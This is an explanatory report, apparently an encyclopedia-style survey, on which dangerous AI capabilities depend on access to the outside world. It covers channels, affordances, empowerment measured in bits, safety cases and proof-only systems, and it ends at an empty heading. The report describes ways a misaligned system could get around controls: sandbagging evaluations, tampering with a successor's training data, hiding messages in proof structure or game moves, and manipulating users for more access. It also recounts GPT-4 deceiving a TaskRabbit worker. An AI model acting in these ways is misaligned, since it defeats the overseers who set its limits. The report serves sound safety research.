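# Which AI capabilities become hazardous only through interaction with the external world

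## The question, the capabilities and the basic terms

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it focuses on particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, persuading people or helping to build weapons. Most of these abilities do harm only when the system's output reaches something outside it, such as a machine it attacks or a person who reads its message. It matters which dangerous abilities depend on this contact, and how heavily, because a developer can restrict a system's contact with the world without reducing its abilities.

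Suppose two AI systems run on the same underlying model and so have the same skills. One can output only formal proofs, which are mathematical arguments in a strict logical language that another program checks line by line. The other has a bank account, a web browser and a list of people it writes to. If both pursue aims their developers never intended, the system with the bank account can do so by sending money, logging in to websites, asking strangers for favours and reading their answers. The proof-writing system can only prove a theorem or fail to prove one, so even if its computations include a plan for emptying somebody's savings, it can't carry out the plan.

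Serious harm of this sort requires both skill and contact with the outside world. A weak chatbot given the same bank account would probably lose the money, so the account alone does not explain the danger. It is harder to determine how much danger each capability still poses without that contact.

### Misalignment, capability, propensity and hazard

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define the term in nearly the same way and add that alignment is always relative to some party, so a system could pursue what its developer intends but not what its user intends.

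An AI system can fail through incompetence without being misaligned. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market. If it misjudges a share price and loses money, the designer did not intend the loss, but the system was still pursuing the designer's goal. Misaligned behaviour is competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous way to distinguish misalignment from other failures, and doubts that the distinction is always deep.

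Under Carlsmith's standard, a machine can be said to have "aims" if people predict its behaviour correctly when they treat it as choosing actions for their expected results. It need not feel or want anything. His definition of a planner also leaves out the system's opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions may still count as one, and so may the proof-writing system.

A capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if it tried and had the means. By this definition, the proof-writing system can be capable of fraud even if it has no way to commit it. A propensity is how likely a system is to use a capability in a given way. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) calls for developers to evaluate dangerous capabilities separately from the propensity to apply them harmfully. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025)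 defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values.

Researchers who worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down, generally think it requires both certain capabilities and certain propensities. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, adopts a division that puts deception, situational awareness, autonomous replication and AI research among the capabilities, and power-seeking, lawlessness and gaming instructions among the propensities.

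Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of whether real systems have these properties, covering eight of them, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. No study met their standard for a firmer finding that a property was present, and the two available studies on autonomous replication had conflicting results. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, which the reviewers say puts them a generation behind. The misaligned system discussed here is therefore mostly hypothetical, and this report assumes it has a bad aim in order to examine what it could then do.

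A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a cyber risk as a chain from a hazard (a model with offensive cyber skills) through an event (an attack) to a consequence (such as damage to critical infrastructure). Under this scheme, the model is a hazard even before anyone connects it to anything, although its skills could also be used for defence and may never lead to harm. One can also call a hazard interaction-dependent if it disappears, or nearly disappears, when the system loses outside access but keeps its capability. The two usages are compatible, but they lead to different remedies because the natural place to start is the model under the first and the connection under the second.

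Misuse differs from misalignment in that a person supplies the harmful aim, and the system may do exactly what that person asks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, although the same hacking skill could be used in both. Misuse and misalignment also differ in how much contact the system itself needs with the outside world. A criminal who asks for attack code can copy it and run it, so the system needs no connection to the victim. A misaligned system by default has no one to do this for it, so it needs its own connection or a person who passes its output along without knowing what it is for.

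### How text becomes action

Most of the systems at issue are built around language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that developers fit to text. It takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again. Repeating these steps produces longer text, such as a letter, a proof or a piece of software.

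According to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a language model learns most of what it knows by being trained to predict how a truncated text continues and to give answers that human raters like. However good the training, the model itself only outputs text and does not directly act on anything external, such as a bank account.

The model's contact with the outside world comes through a second, ordinary program that surrounds it. This program adds to the model's input a description of the available tools and the format for requesting one. To request a payment, for example, the model writes a line in that format with the name of the payment tool, an amount and a recipient. The surrounding program detects the line, pauses the model and uses those details to run the payment code. It then adds the bank's reply, whether a confirmation or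 an error, to the text so far and restarts the model from there. The model can therefore base its next request on the last result, and a long enough series of requests can book a trip, repair a website or empty a bank account.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* distinguishes AI models, systems and agents. A model is the engine of an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans, adapts them over many uncertain steps and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight", for instance by creating files, acting on the web or handing tasks to other agents.

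In this design, the program that receives the model's text determines whether it leads to an action. If developers remove the payment tool, the model can still write a payment request, including the amount and recipient, but no code will carry it out. Developers can also keep the tool but have the program ask a person before each payment, so that the model has the tool but needs permission to use it. Neither change alters the model's skill. A person who follows the model's written instructions can also turn its text into action, more slowly than a program and perhaps with more judgement.

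Testing a model alone does not establish how it will behave when combined with additions such as external tools. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend testing models both with and without such additions. They also recommend testing again before launching an update that gives a model more tools, if the update could raise the risk.

### What the published lists contain

Several authors have listed the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six, which he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes how each would help a system trying to take control of the world. For example, the system could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, technology research to develop military force and surveillance, and economic productivity to raise funds. An ability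 counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Carlsmith sets a lower bar for what he calls "advanced capabilities", which a system has if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world".

Shevlane and colleagues name nine dangerous capabilities to test for, and do not claim the list is complete. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, discuss the behaviours and skills that would make a system dangerous once it had escaped control. The entries are sorted below by what each ability acts on.

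| Acts on | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Social manipulation | Social persuasion and manipulation | Deception; persuasion and manipulation | Deception; persuasion and influence |
| Computers | Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offence; self-proliferation | Programming and cybersecurity |
| Institutions and markets | Economic productivity | Business, military and political strategy | Political strategy | |
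| Laboratories and physical equipment | Technology research | Scientific research; engineering | Weapons acquisition | |
| AI systems | Intelligence amplification | | AI development | AI research; collusion and conflict between AI systems |
| Nothing in particular | Strategizing | | Long-horizon planning; situational awareness | General skills and long-term planning |

The sorting is rough, and some entries could go in two rows. Still, most entries name something done to people, machines or institutions, and the first two rows have an entry in every column. The descriptions in Shevlane and colleagues' list show this contact with the outside world more clearly than the labels do. Cyber-offence includes making good decisions once the model is inside a network and evading the people and software that watch for intruders. Self-proliferation, a system's ability to spread and sustain copies of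 itself, includes earning revenue and buying computing power with it.

The bottom row is the exception. A long-horizon plan affects nobody until someone or something carries it out. Situational awareness is a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used, together with its knowledge of facts about itself, such as which company trained it. Shevlane and colleagues include it because it would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. Even political strategy has a part that needs little contact with the outside world. They say one sign of it would be a high score in forecasting competitions, which a forecaster can achieve without influencing any of the events.

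Mathematics is not in any of the four lists, though it appears in the surrounding text as a measure of how capable machines have become. Bengio and colleagues mention systems that beat the vast majority of humans at mathematics competitions, and in the next sentence give persuasion and hacking as examples of dangerous capabilities. They write that these make a wider set of real-world actions possible, through people and through digitally controlled infrastructure.

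The absence of mathematics from these lists is weaker evidence that it is harmless than it may seem. Carlsmith selects for tasks that confer power, and Bostrom for abilities useful in taking over the world, so neither would list a skill that has no direct effect on anyone, however much it contributed to the skills they do list. Shevlane and colleagues say that they leave out many generally useful abilities, such as understanding text, despite their possible relevance, and they may have left out mathematical reasoning for the same reason. The lists are also not all independent of one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a category of dangerous capabilities whose eight entries correspond closely to eight of Shevlane and colleagues' nine, with only long-horizon planning missing, so it appears to have drawn on their list rather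 than reached the same one independently.

Bostrom points out that one narrow ability can produce others. For example, a system that is very good at AI research could use that ability to build the social skills it lacks. A table of separate skills hides this, so each row is only a guide to where an ability's effects begin.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes an objection from the opposite side, made by the computer scientist Ernest Davis in his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans an enormous gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, so a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. If he is right, ability alone is a poor guide to danger, and we also need to know what the ability connects to. Carlsmith similarly notes that the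 tasks that yield power can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

### Why the location of the hazard matters

Carlsmith sorts the ways of preventing misaligned power-seeking by whether the designer tries to control the system's objectives, capabilities or circumstances. Bengio and colleagues offer more specific versions: confining a system's knowledge to a single domain, limiting how far ahead it plans, or reducing the scope of its actions.

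When a hazard lies in a system's contact with the outside world, restricting access can work even if the system's aims are wrong. The developer of the proof-writing system does not need to know what the system's aims are, provided that it outputs only proofs and no proof can hurt anyone. This is attractive because aims are hard to verify. It is also consistent with Uuk and colleagues' definitions, in which alignment is sufficient but not necessary for control, because safety measures might still restrain an unaligned system. When a hazard lies in the skill, meaning that any worthwhile use of the system would already involve enough contact to do harm, restricting access achieves little. The developer then has to limit the skill or get the aims right.

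Shevlane and colleagues say that deployment, when a developer makes a model available for use, greatly increases its exposure to the external world and therefore the possible risk. They favour deploying models gradually, but they think a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose extreme risk even in a restricted, scaled-back deployment. Their rule of thumb, which makes no allowance for limited access, is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

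Restricting AI systems also makes them less useful. A system that only writes proofs, for example, is safe partly because most customers have no use for it. Carlsmith argues that many of the tasks people want done, such as running a company or a series of experiments, call for a system that plans and understands its situation, and that leaving these tasks to people would greatly limit what AI can be used for.

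Testing is also difficult, because researchers who want to find out whether a system can manipulate strangers must at some point let it talk to strangers. When the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cite this case as an example of an evaluation that itself exposes a model to the world, and warn that a badly run test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. Researchers can avoid that risk by testing in artificial settings, but they learn less. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real deployment, and they suspect that for the most dangerous properties no responsible experiment could produce such results.

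## What counts as interaction with the external world

For an AI system, the external world is everything outside the computation that produces its outputs, including other computers, physical equipment and the people who read those outputs. A channel is any route by which information enters the system or its outputs affect something outside it. An internet connection and a person who prints the system's answers and gives them to someone else are both channels.

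### Receiving information, producing effects and feedback

A system can have contact with the world in three ways. It can receive information, as a forecasting program does when it reads a file of yesterday's temperatures. It can produce effects, as the program does when it issues a storm warning and a harbour closes. It can also do both in a loop, where information about the effects of its earlier outputs, called feedback, helps it choose its next output.

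A system can have one kind of contact without the others. For example, a program that reads share prices and writes reports that nobody opens receives a lot of information but affects nothing. If a program sends one letter and shuts down before the reply arrives, it has an effect but gets no feedback.

Feedback can make the same skill far more effective. Suppose a system has to open a lock with three dials of ten digits each. If the lock gives no sign until all three digits are right, the system may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the system can solve the dials one at a time, in at most 30 tries. Replies help a fraudster in a similar way, because a suspicious answer shows which part of the story to change.

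Someone who inspects actions one at a time can miss progress that is visible only across the series. Each turn of a combination lock's dial, for example, looks like a failed attempt. *Position* (2025) argues that regulators should assess AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

Some definitions of an agent include a loop between sensing and acting. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. One of them, from Franklin and Graesser (1997), describes a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "so as to affect what it senses in the future".

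In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure the two directions of the loop separately. Plasticity is how much a system's observations can influence its actions, and empowerment is how much its actions can influence its later observations. They prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, because both measure how much the environment's outputs can influence the system's actions. They also speculate that something with inputs and outputs is an agent exactly when both quantities are above zero. By that standard, neither the unread share-price program nor a machine that ignores its inputs is an agent, although the machine could still do damage.

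### Hard cases at the boundary

An AI system interacts with the external world even if only one person reads its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. The first adviser can also affect the world, through its customer. If the customer manages a pension fund and follows every recommendation, the adviser moves as much money as the system that trades directly. The number of readers is therefore a poor measure of how much contact a system has with the world.

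A recurring argument in AI safety debates is that a person who relays an AI system's output to the outside world is not a safeguard. If a system designs a dangerous DNA sequence, it makes little difference whether the sequence goes straight to a laboratory or a person first retypes it into an email, because the laboratory receives the same sequence. This argument seems right when the person can't judge what the sequence does, but not when they can and are free to refuse.

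Code that someone else runs later is harder to classify. The system that wrote it may no longer be running and may never receive the results, but the effect still comes from its output. Unlike a letter, code can also contain its own feedback loop. A program can try a password, read the response and try another without the model that wrote it, so a model with no feedback channel can produce a program that has one. A developer who counts only the tools connected to the model will underestimate its access if customers run its code on machines with wider connections.

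During training, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that later outputs score better. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish offline from online training. In offline training, developers collect the data beforehand and the model predicts parts of it, so its outputs mostly have no effect on the world. In online training, the data come from the model's own outputs and usually from its interactions with an environment, which may be real people talking with it. They consider online training similar to deployment because the system's outputs can affect people in both cases.

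A system in offline training can reasonably be called isolated, because the model's outputs affect only the next version of the model. If that version later gets an email account, any influence those outputs had on training reaches the outside world after a delay. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a related scenario, in which an AI system working inside its developer's company tampers with its successor's training data.

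A simulation affects the external world if people act on its results, and there is little reason to run one if nobody will. The simulated actions themselves do no outside harm. If a system bankrupts a simulated company, nobody loses a job, and the operator can reset the simulation. But in one of Balesni and colleagues' scenarios, a system with very dangerous hacking skills deliberately performs badly in tests, so that its evaluators rate it as a medium risk. That rating could hurt people if developers rely on it when they decide what to connect the system to.

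### Whether every output is an action

These cases may suggest that there is no boundary. Some AI safety researchers have similarly claimed that every output of an AI system affects the world. Others reply that this is also true of a program that plays the arcade game Pac-Man, and that the best possible Pac-Man moves are harmless.

Every running program affects the external world in some way, but that fact doesn't distinguish between channels of interaction. A Pac-Man program uses electricity, warms the room and changes the colours on a screen. Its choice of moves has practically no effect on the electricity bill. The moves do determine what happens in the maze, but nothing there harms anyone. For each channel, then, one can ask whether different outputs would lead to different outcomes that matter to somebody.

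The reply also assumes that the program does not reason about people. An ordinary Pac-Man program doesn't, and its controller affects only the maze, so there are two separate reasons to expect it to be harmless. A misaligned system with broad knowledge of the world might reason about people a great deal. If its only output were a Pac-Man controller, the controller's limits would be the only protection. Even that protection would weaken if someone watched the game, because the system could send the viewer a message by tracing letters with its path through the maze.

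### Levels of impact and kinds of environment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat interaction with the environment as a matter of degree. They define efficacy as an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it, and say it depends on both how much the agent can change within its environment and how consequential that environment is.

They distinguish four levels of impact. An agent at the lowest level can only observe. One with minor impact has few actions available, or its actions have limited effects that are typically local and temporary. One with intermediate impact can make substantial and lasting changes, and one with comprehensive impact has almost full control of its environment.

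They also distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operator can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs, decide what to do or carry out the actions. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects directly, and some results may be irreversible. Combining the two scales gives a score from E.0 to E.5.

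| Kind of environment | Can only observe | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated by people | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The table helps explain why the same skill can be trivial in one setting and alarming in another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same underlying model's profile may vary greatly with its environment and the tools people give it.

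Some of the scores are odd, though. A Pac-Man player with complete mastery of its maze gets E.3, while a chatbot that slightly influences a real person gets E.2. Most people would worry more about the chatbot. A system that moves money between bank accounts by itself does not fit any row well, since no person mediates the transfer and the system touches no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores only as heuristics. They say the weighting of the three environments may need adjustment, and that the table could also account for speed, scale and reversibility.

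### Measuring influence in bits

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues used information theory to define a more exact measure, which they called empowerment. A system's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between its actions and later states of its environment.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If A stands for the system's actions and S for the later state of the environment, then

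I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions.

Suppose a system has four buttons and each turns on a different lamp. If it presses them equally often, there are two bits of uncertainty about which lamp will light, and knowing which button it pressed removes all of it, so its empowerment is two bits. If two of the buttons turn on a red lamp and the other two a green one, the system can bring about only two results, and its empowerment is one bit. If the buttons are disconnected, its empowerment is zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that empowerment is zero when actions do nothing and log₂ N bits when an agent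 can reliably choose among N distinguishable states.

Unreliable control sharply reduces empowerment. Suppose the system has two buttons, each meant to light its own lamp, but the buttons work only half the time and otherwise one of the two lamps lights at random. The intended lamp then lights three times out of four, and empowerment falls from one bit to about 0.19 bits.

Empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of choosing actions, so it does not depend on how the system actually behaves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes it as potential influence and notes that, for the human agents it studies, the maximization scores their situation and does not predict what they will do. A random-number generator connected to a bank account thus has as much empowerment as an expert swindler with the same connection.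 Empowerment is therefore a measure of access, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* likewise treats it as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment.

Versions of the measure differ in where they detect the effect. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. This definition suits a robot learning what it can control, but it leaves out too much for judging hazards. If a system sends someone fatal advice and receives no reply, its sensors register none of the harm. Measuring the state of the environment, as *Goal Revelation* does, captures such cases.

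The original definition covers a series of actions that the agent fixes in advance. When the agent can respond to what it sees, ordinary mutual information may overstate its influence. For example, if a program reads the weather forecast and prints "umbrella" when rain is likely, its outputs correlate strongly with wet streets, even though it has no effect on the rain.

Researchers correct for this with directed information, which James Massey proposed in 1990. At each step, it measures how much the agent's actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already did. For the umbrella program, the directed information is zero, because anyone who has seen the forecast learns nothing more about the rain from the printout. Abel and colleagues cite a conservation law, later proved by James and Peter Massey, which states that the mutual information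 between two sequences equals the sum of the directed information in each direction. The total correlation between a system and its surroundings is therefore exactly the system's influence on its surroundings plus their influence on the system.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment could quantify their levels of impact. On their scale from 0 to 1, an agent has limited impact below 0.33 and comprehensive impact from 0.67 upwards. Empowerment measured in bits can exceed 1, so anyone applying the scale would first need a rule for converting bits into a value between 0 and 1.

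### Why few bits can still do great harm

A proof checker is a program that mechanically tests whether a formal proof is valid. If only its verdict, "valid" or "not valid", leaves the machine, each proof conveys at most one bit, which lets a system choose between two messages. A page of English has about 3,000 characters. By a common estimate that accounts for how predictable English is, each character carries roughly one bit, so the page conveys about 3,000 bits. The number of possible messages of that size has about 900 digits.

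A single bit cannot carry a working computer virus, a detailed plan or a persuasive letter. But this limit applies to each use, and a checker that reports one verdict a minute can convey up to 1,440 bits in a day. This is one reason to count bits over a whole period, as *Goal Revelation* does, and not only per step.

Counting bits also leaves out what the recipient does with them. Suppose someone photographs a mushroom they have picked and asks a system whether it is safe to eat. The answer is a single bit, and a false "yes" can kill. An experienced collector given the same answer might check the gills and throw the mushroom away. The same message over the same channel can therefore do more or less harm, depending on how ready the recipient is to act on it. Similarly, if a chemical plant installs new control software as soon as the proof checker reports "valid", one bit determines which program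 runs the plant.

A channel of k bits lets a system choose among at most 2ᵏ outcomes, but it does not limit how bad each outcome is. If one of two possible outcomes is a disaster, one bit is enough to select it. A program can also write billions of bits to a disk that its owner wipes every night without harming anyone. A narrow channel gives good protection when people have checked that every outcome it can select is acceptable. The best argument for keeping channels narrow is that two outcomes are much easier to check than a set whose size is a 900-digit number.

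### Affordances and permissions

Channels describe how influence travels. When developers decide what to give a system, they usually think about particular resources, such as an email account or a code interpreter. Sharkey and colleagues call these affordances, meaning the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system. Affordances include tools, the number of people the system interacts with, and how much other systems rely on it.

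"A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" distinguishes three kinds of capability by the affordances they assume. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do after obtaining more affordances from its present position.

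A trained chatbot that sits unused in storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it lacks the reachable and contextual capabilities to do so until someone loads it onto a computer and runs it. Sharkey and colleagues say that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator page. Six-digit addition is then one of its reachable capabilities, but not one of its contextual ones.

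A capability as defined earlier is an absolute capability in these terms. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) explains that philosophers similarly distinguish generic from specific capabilities. "Jian can hit a home run" states a generic capability, and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" states a specific one. Jian would still have the generic capability without a bat at hand.

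Not everyone uses "capability" this way. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, define capabilities as the actions an AI system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it has access to. By this definition, sending a payment is a capability of a system with a payment tool, and the system loses that capability if the tool is removed. They define the term this way because many different tools enable the same action, and rules about each tool would soon be out of date. The meaning of a statement like "the model has no capability for fraud" therefore depends on which usage applies. It may mean that the model is bad at deceiving people, or only that it has no email account.

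Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) later extended the scheme in a report on loss of control from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and employs most of Sharkey's co-authors. They call capabilities and propensities intrinsic factors, and argue that researchers still understand too little about how these contribute to loss of control. So they concentrate on three extrinsic factors that people can manage now: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

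Deployment context is a system's intended use and the environment it runs in. The report advises developers to determine whether the context is high-stakes, as in military use, critical infrastructure or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, they should ask whether the task requires it, consider every action it would allow, and restrict it as far as feasible.

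A system's permissions are its authorizations to use its affordances. For example, an AI office assistant may have an email account as an affordance but permission to write only to colleagues. Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, a long-standing computer security rule that each program gets only the permissions its task requires. They add that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions.

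A permission should count as a limit on a misaligned system's access only if something other than the system's own compliance enforces it. If the mail server rejects every message to an outside address, the restriction holds regardless of the system's goals. A restriction that exists only in the system's instructions depends on its propensity to comply, which can't be assumed when the system is misaligned.

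European policy makes a similar separation. Companies can follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission approved the Code, which is voluntary, and OpenAI is among the companies that signed it. An appendix to the Code's chapter on safety and security sorts the sources of large-scale risk into three groups: model capabilities, model propensities, and model affordances together with other sources. A company that follows the Code thus has to consider what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings let it do. Stix and colleagues note that the Code also names loss of control as a risk that companies must assess and mitigate.

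Access, then, is the whole set of channels, affordances and permissions that a system has at a given time.

### A test for interaction-dependent hazards

A hazard is interaction-dependent if it almost disappears when the AI has no access to the external world. One can test for this by comparing the expected harm in four situations: with both the skill and the access, with only the skill, with only the access, and with neither. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability.

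One example is a misaligned system that would commit fraud if it could. The skill is writing convincing lies, and the access is an email account and a bank account. The figures below are invented and show victims' expected losses in thousands of dollars a year.

| Invented figures | No email or bank account | Email and bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled at fraud | 0 | 20 |
| Skilled at fraud | 1 | 1,000 |

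Taking both accounts away from the skilled system reduces the expected loss from 1,000 to 1, so on these figures the hazard depends on interaction. The skill matters too, because an unskilled system with the same accounts causes an expected loss of only 20 (upper right cell). Subtracting the losses from skill alone and access alone leaves 1,000 − 1 − 20 = 979, the part of the loss that arises only from the combination.

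The appropriate remedy would change if the figures were different. If the unskilled system caused a loss of 950, nearly all the danger would come from the connection, as it might when an unskilled program controls the gates of a dam. If the skilled system still caused a loss of 400 without accounts, perhaps because people repeated its lies to each other, taking away the accounts would leave much of the problem.

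The 1 in the lower left cell could stand for a certain loss of $1,000 a year or for one chance in 10,000 of losing $10 million. The expected harm is equal, but many people would accept the first and refuse the second. Because an average can hide a rare catastrophe, anyone who uses the test for severe hazards should also look at the worst cases.

The table can also have separate entries for each kind of contact. Again using invented figures, the skilled system might cause a loss of 1 if it can only read email, 150 if it can send messages but never sees the replies, and 1,000 if it can send messages and read the replies. Most of the danger would then come from feedback, and a developer could prevent much of the loss by withholding the replies.

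### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers have begun to consider safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause significant harm if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. Balesni and colleagues outline safety cases for scheming, which they define as a system pursuing misaligned aims covertly and strategically. They multiply three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does.

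With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the product is one in 100. Restricting the system's access mainly affects the last factor. Lowering that factor from 0.2 to 0.002 reduces the product to one in 10,000, although the system is as skilled and as badly disposed as before. Balesni and colleagues find the decomposition helpful for organizing an argument, but they think numerical estimates would very likely be miscalibrated at present.

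Developers can argue in two ways that an AI system is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome. In a harm inability argument, they claim that the system isn't capable enough to cause one, even if people make no attempt to prevent it. In a harm control argument, they accept that the system might be capable enough but claim that protective measures would stop it. They must then test those measures extensively against attempts to get around them, on the assumption that the system itself would try.

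Limited access could count as either part of a system's setting or a protective measure. If a system has no internet connection because its task never required one, the developer could treat the missing connection as part of the setting and argue that the system is unable to cause harm there. If the developer removed the connection because the system seemed dangerous, its absence looks like a protective measure, and the developer would have to show that the system can't restore it. Requiring this in both cases seems right, because a misaligned system might have a use for the connection regardless of why it is missing.

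### Whether skill and access vary independently

The table assumes that access can change while skill stays constant. This is doubtful, partly because incoming information can itself add skill. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot attack computers but may gain that ability when someone puts the documentation for attack software into its prompt. A developer who cuts off web browsing may therefore remove some skill along with the access. The lower left cell then looks safer than it should, because it no longer describes an equally skilled system.

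The line between absolute and reachable capabilities also depends on what counts as part of the AI system. Sharkey and colleagues include standing instructions and attached databases, so documentation stored there adds to the system's absolute capabilities. The same documentation on a website the system can visit adds only to its reachable capabilities. Whoever fills in the table has to decide where the system ends and use that boundary for all four cells.

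More skilled systems may also get more access to the external world. People have more reason to connect them, and Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give advanced systems wider affordances and permissions. Skilled systems are also more attractive to thieves, and more likely to be able to copy themselves out of their developer's computers or persuade people to grant them more access. Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", meaning separate dimensions, but warn that the two may become positively correlated in highly capable systems.

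The correlation makes the test harder to carry out, but not meaningless. Height and weight are correlated, yet a person can lose ten kilograms and stay the same height. But researchers can't fill in the table by surveying the systems in use, because few very skilled systems will lack access. They would have to restrict one system's access and check that its skill is unchanged.

The upper row is harder. Researchers can't delete one skill from a model and be sure that the rest is unchanged, so they would normally have to use a weaker model, which differs in other ways too. They also can't be certain that a skill is absent. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a system can do something but can't conclusively show that it can't.

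## Pure mathematical reasoning

Mathematics is the clearest contrast to hacking or persuasion because a system can prove a hard theorem without breaking into a computer or writing to anyone. If any very strong ability can be harmless in isolation, this one should be. People have still proposed several ways a theorem-proving system could do damage, some of which require more contact with the external world than others.

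### The strongest case for harmlessness

The case for harmlessness assumes that people give the system a mathematical statement written in a formal language, the system returns a proof, a separate program checks the proof, and only the verdict leaves the machine. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses this as a common proposal. Its main objection is that nobody has named a statement whose proof would prevent a catastrophe, which questions the proposal's usefulness rather than its safety.

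In most recent cases the checker is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in Lean, which translates it into a long series of elementary steps. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

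A faultless proof checker severely restricts a misaligned system, whatever its aims. If a statement is false, no output from the system will make the checker return "valid". If the statement is true, the system can supply a proof or withhold it, so it controls only which true statements people learn are true. With 20 true statements, it can choose among about a million sets of verdicts (2²⁰), none of which would lead anyone to believe a falsehood. The people who wrote the statements can also decide beforehand what they will do after each verdict.

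The argument depends on throwing the proof away. Every theorem has many proofs, and a system could choose among them to send a message. In November 2026, a mathematician released a proof 17 million lines long that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. If each line of such a proof allowed a free choice between two equivalent forms, such as the order of two steps, the proof could carry 17 million bits. At about 3,000 bits a page, that is more than 5,000 pages of English. The proof would still be valid, so the checker would accept it. Someone would have to decode the message, but letting people read the proofs still gives the system far more access to the outside world than deleting them would.

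### How good AI systems are at mathematics

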